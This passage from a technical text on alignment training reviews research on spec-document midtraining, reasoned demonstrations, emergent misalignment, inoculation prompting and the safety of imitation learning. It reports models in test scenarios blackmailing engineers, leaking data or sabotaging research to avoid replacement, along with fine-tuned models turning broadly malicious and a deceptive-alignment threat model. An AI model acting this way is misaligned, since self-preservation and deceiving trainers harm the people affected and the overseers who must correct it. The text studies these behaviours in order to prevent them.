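They illustrate the effect with demonstrations that express cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. They wrote a spec for each of the two broader values and trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on the documents matching each spec. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese data. Afterwards, one copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and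 fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

This result has not replicated reliably. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models, as closely as the published material allowed. They point out that documents about American values can make a model more pro-American even without the cheese demonstrations. To isolate the combined effect, they measured how much the documents changed the model when the cheese demonstrations followed, and subtracted the change from the documents alone. Of the twelve combinations of model and value, six showed a clear positive effect, one a marginal effect and five none. Llama's pro-American score rose by 0.16, but its affordability score did not rise. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once, but their results suggest that the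 outcome of the cheese experiment is possible rather than typical.

The method did better on a more serious test, *agentic misalignment* scenarios, in which a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by causing harm, such as leaking confidential information. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation and fine-tuned on ordinary single-turn conversations that followed it. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model took a harmful action.

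| Model | Before this training | SFT with written reasoning | Spec documents, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues tested the released models again and got similar figures, so this evidence is firmer than the cheese.

Documents may matter less when there are many demonstrations. Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. For Qwen2.5-32B, adding the documents had roughly the same effect as using forty times more fine-tuning data. For Qwen3-32B, though, SFT with written reasoning did as well as the documents at the largest sizes, where both approaches brought misbehaviour close to zero. Either the model had learned the same thing from the larger dataset as from the documents, or the test was too easy to show a difference.

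The team also compared ways to write a spec. Some models trained on a bare list of five rules reinterpreted the rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time. Adding more detailed sub-rules reduced the figure to 12%, and adding explanations of about the same length reduced it to 2%.

### Demonstrations that give reasons

Another remedy is to put the reasons into the demonstrations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic did this with Claude after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and three *honeypots*, test scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

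The team first generated scenarios much like the tests. It collected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the harmful option and fine-tuned the model on them. Although every transcript showed the right action, the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

The team then generated new responses with an added system prompt that told the model, for example, to be transparent and to leave final decisions to people. It removed this prompt before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation more, whereas the earlier ones had often ignored the harmful option.

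| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining the harmful option | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining it and giving ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The log loss helps to explain why reasons matter. An assistant that overlooks a chance to blackmail someone and one that rejects blackmail on principle take the same action but write different explanations. The loss includes the tokens of the explanation, so it can distinguish motives that can't be told apart from the action alone. This doesn't prove that the model acts on the reasons it gives. The tests measure conduct, and the added system prompt could have changed the responses in other ways.

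The last row of the table is the strongest evidence for transfer. In this dataset, a person faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, with no tools and no threat to itself. Training on this advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data modelled on the test. A model wrote each response, then rewrote it using the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's equivalent of a model spec. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour was 19% without this rewriting.

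Training on scenarios that resemble the test can also make the test misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods.

#### Documents and chats

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the misbehaviour came from pretraining. Claude's earlier safety data was almost all chats without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar scenario, the model continues the prompt as if it were the start of a dramatic story about an AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

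They therefore trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. To compare formats, they also turned the documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the same information. The documents taught facts about the constitution better and led to fewer invented answers, but the difference between formats was much smaller on open-ended questions. The team's explanation resembles Gao's argument about invented facts. A chat that contains unfamiliar information may teach the model either that the information is true or that the assistant makes things up when asked about the subject.

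The evidence comes from a developer studying its own models, using its own training data and mostly its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why the methods work, that other organisations may get different results, and that the methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards in RL.

### A few contrary examples

Baines and colleagues built a setting where they could control which motive the demonstrations supported. In a fictional world, a model assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow the Charter, a set of egalitarian rules that never mention cost, or choose the cheapest crew to maximise profit. They trained the 110-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed one principle or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both principles favoured the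 same crew.

When the principles later conflicted, the model trained on Charter documents followed the Charter in 90% of cases, and the model trained on profit documents chose profit in 92%. The demonstrations fit both motives equally well, so the documents determined which one each model followed. The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) with ones that contradicted the documents. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the other model fell from 92% to 46%.

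The fall looks less strange in light of Bayes' rule. The other 98% of the assignments carry no information about which motive the demonstrator had, so the only evidence is the 164 replacements, which all favour the same motive. A model that minimises the log loss should follow them. This is a practical worry because no developer can check millions of demonstrations for a few that favour the wrong motive. Conversation may not expose the problem either. The model that had switched to profit still discussed and endorsed the Charter about as often as the one that had not.

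The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations of particular rules. The team demonstrated only five of the Charter's seven clauses during fine-tuning. For the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53% and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two clauses without worked examples.

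In another experiment, the documents described an invented programming language called Python 4. Fine-tuning on demonstrations of four of its rules reduced the use of four other rules that the demonstrations never used. GLM-4.5-Air applied these other rules in 74.6% of test problems before fine-tuning and in 49.6% after about a thousand examples.

In their version of the email-agent test, the midtrained Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% when 2% of the examples opposed the spec. Without the documents the rate was 65%, so the documents still gave some protection. When 20% of the examples opposed the spec, the midtrained model took harmful actions 67% of the time, as often as before any of this training.

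The two teams also got different results after RL. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the documents lasted through RL. In Baines and colleagues' trading task, the documents produced a gap in Charter-following of 34% after SFT but only 8% after RL without written reasoning. This may be because Anthropic's RL rewarded harmless behaviour, which agreed with the documents, whereas the trading task rewarded choices that fitted both motives. Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model per condition and used simple fictional tasks. They also expect frontier developers to have better methods than those published.

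### Narrow demonstrations with broad effects

Although demonstrations of good conduct often teach too little, some demonstrations of bad conduct can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

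In their controls, training on secure code had no such effect, as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts. Training on the same flawed code also mostly had no such effect when the prompt presented it as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The flawed code was the same with and without the security-course prompt, so the broad change must have depended on what the context implied about the assistant who wrote it.

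Bayes' rule again gives a rough picture. Suppose a base model can continue text as a malicious assistant or as a helpful but sometimes careless one, and the malicious one starts with a probability of 1%. The malicious assistant adds a hidden flaw to a program 90% of the time, and the careless one does so 5% of the time. After one flawed program, the probability of malice is 15%. After two it is 77%, and after three it is 98%. If the user had asked for the flaw for a class, both assistants would supply it equally often, and the probability would stay at 1%. Real models don't change this completely, and most still answer most questions normally.

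Several findings support the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already had:

- *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found an internal feature for a "toxic persona" whose strength controls the effect. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on unrelated subjects, reversed the misalignment.
- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* located a small set of directions in the model's internal activations before any fine-tuning. Removing them during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced rates of up to 45.4%.
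- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates such features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination.
- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict how a model would answer each test question after fine-tuning from its activations beforehand.

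None of this settles why the model changes so broadly when a narrow change would fit the data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which the model learned the broad change more easily. It also cites an objection from Minder and colleagues that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training. Even harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music can produce the effect, so malice in the data is not the whole explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open because researchers have tested each explanation on a different mix of models and data. It also notes that the results vary in kind, with insecure code tending to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, and incorrect advice producing models that give harmful recommendations. Ren and colleagues saw a willingness to help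 with harmful requests after training on long mathematical reasoning, which shows that the data need not contain any bad conduct.

### Inoculation prompting

The security-course control suggests a way to prevent the effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) leave the demonstrations unchanged but add a system prompt with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then remove the prompt after training.

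In the simplest test, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without the capitals.

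The same approach works on emergent misalignment. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it in models trained on insecure code, on exploiting faulty rewards and on the unpopular tastes, and they still learned the narrow behaviour. The content of the prompt matters, since a prompt about subtle errors in code also worked but a similar one that didn't mention errors failed.

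Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This fits the gradient of the log loss, which pushes up an observed token's logit by $1 - p$. If the first Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05. Anthropic's experiments seem to show the reverse effect. Training reduced misbehaviour more when Kutasov and colleagues put a prompt encouraging ruthlessness before well-behaved responses, as one would expect if good conduct is more surprising in that context.

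But the trait does not disappear. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt as mild as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then, as a different remedy, on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model passed the standard test almost perfectly, but it gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the system prompt resembled the coding data. Moving the inoculation to midtraining doesn't remove the problem either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), prompts containing the special token from training raised misalignment, often even when they negated the instruction.

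One would expect these results from the likelihood objective. Demonstrations constrain a model's behavior in contexts like their own, and a model can fit two sets of demonstrations by behaving well in one context and badly in another.

### Is an imitator as safe as its demonstrators?

Some researchers think that imitation is a safe way to build even very capable systems. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue as follows:

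1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be easy to tell apart from any human.
4. An advanced imitator would imitate humans well, so it would very likely do neither.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite view. One of these is deceptive alignment, in which training produces an agent inside the network with goals of its own. The agent imitates people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its goals once developers release the model. They reply that nothing the agent observes in training would lead it to believe there is an outside world that its outputs can change. They add that if another part of the network already predicts human behaviour, the agent only approves the prediction. This adds nothing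 to accuracy, so gradient descent would put the agent's parameters to better use.

The main argument is weakest when its first and fourth premises are combined. Since no human has had the power to take control, no demonstration shows what people do with it. An imitator with such power would be in a state that its data do not cover. The likelihood does not constrain its behaviour there, so that behaviour would depend on its earlier training. The argument also covers only imitators of people, but models wrote most of the demonstrations in a dataset like Olmo 3's, and RL usually follows SFT.

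#### What imitation means when the imitator cannot match

In *Against mimicry*, published on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questions the fourth premise. He writes that a copycat is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". But an imitator whose abilities differ from its demonstrator's has to do something else, and the closest match to the demonstrator's behavior may be a bad choice.

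Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over 5% of the time. A robot can knock them over in the same way, but it needs ten seconds to stack them, and the person never takes that long. We want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. However, he argues that by many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

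The result depends on the measure. The table compares the two KL divergences, in nats, with total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes.

| Robot | Total variation | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0.95 | 3.00 | infinite |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 0.95 | infinite | infinite |
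| Always stacks slowly | 1 | infinite | infinite |

Reverse KL is clearly lowest for the robot that always fails. Total variation is the same for that robot and any other that fails at least 5% of the time. Forward KL, which SFT minimises, is infinite in every row because the robot can never stack the blocks in three seconds, so it ranks none of them above another. No measure in the table ranks the useful robot above the rest.

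#### How close is close enough

Even an imitator that can match its demonstrators will not match them exactly, and a small average difference can still include rare, disastrous acts. Suppose the forward KL divergence over whole responses is 0.0002 nats, which would be a very close copy. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{0.0002/2} = 0.01$, so the model's probability of any given act exceeds the demonstrator's by at most one percentage point.

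For an act that the demonstrator never performs, this allows up to 1%, but the KL divergence itself sets a tighter limit. If the model performs the act with probability $\varepsilon$, it has only $1 - \varepsilon$ left for everything the demonstrator does. The best it can do is scale the demonstrator's probabilities down by that factor, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) \;\ge\; -\log(1 - \varepsilon)$$

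If the divergence is 0.0002, $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.02%. The table gives the highest probability the model could assign to an act, given how often the demonstrator performs it.

| Demonstrator's probability | Limit at a KL of 0.0002 | Limit at a KL of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 51% | 57% |

Even 0.02% allows 200 such acts in a million responses, and real models are much further from their demonstrators than this. At a gap of 10 nats, which is only 0.01 nats per token in a 1,000-token response, up to 99.995% of a model's responses could contain an act the demonstrators never performed. These are worst cases, and a gap of that size usually comes from harmless differences in wording. But we can't tell from the held-out loss whether it does.

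RL after SFT can make the remaining probability matter more. Developers often penalise the model during RL for its KL divergence from the starting model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent when the starting model only predicts what a trusted policy would do. By the formula for the nearest always-correct model, an act with a probability of one in a million under the starting model can become certain with a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats.

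A real guarantee seems to require an imitator that can ask for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes one that keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 to one action and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 to the only alternative. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and lets the demonstrator choose with the remaining probability of 0.2. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

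"Fully General Online Imitation Learning" studies an imitator that can ask the demonstrator for help. It proves that events that are unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, and that requests for help become rarer over time. In a simulated travel agency whose clients leave if the recommendations don't suit them, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The proof assumes that the true demonstrator is among the candidate models and is always available to answer. Ordinary SFT meets neither condition, because it trains a single model on a fixed dataset and has no way to hand a decision back to the demonstrator.
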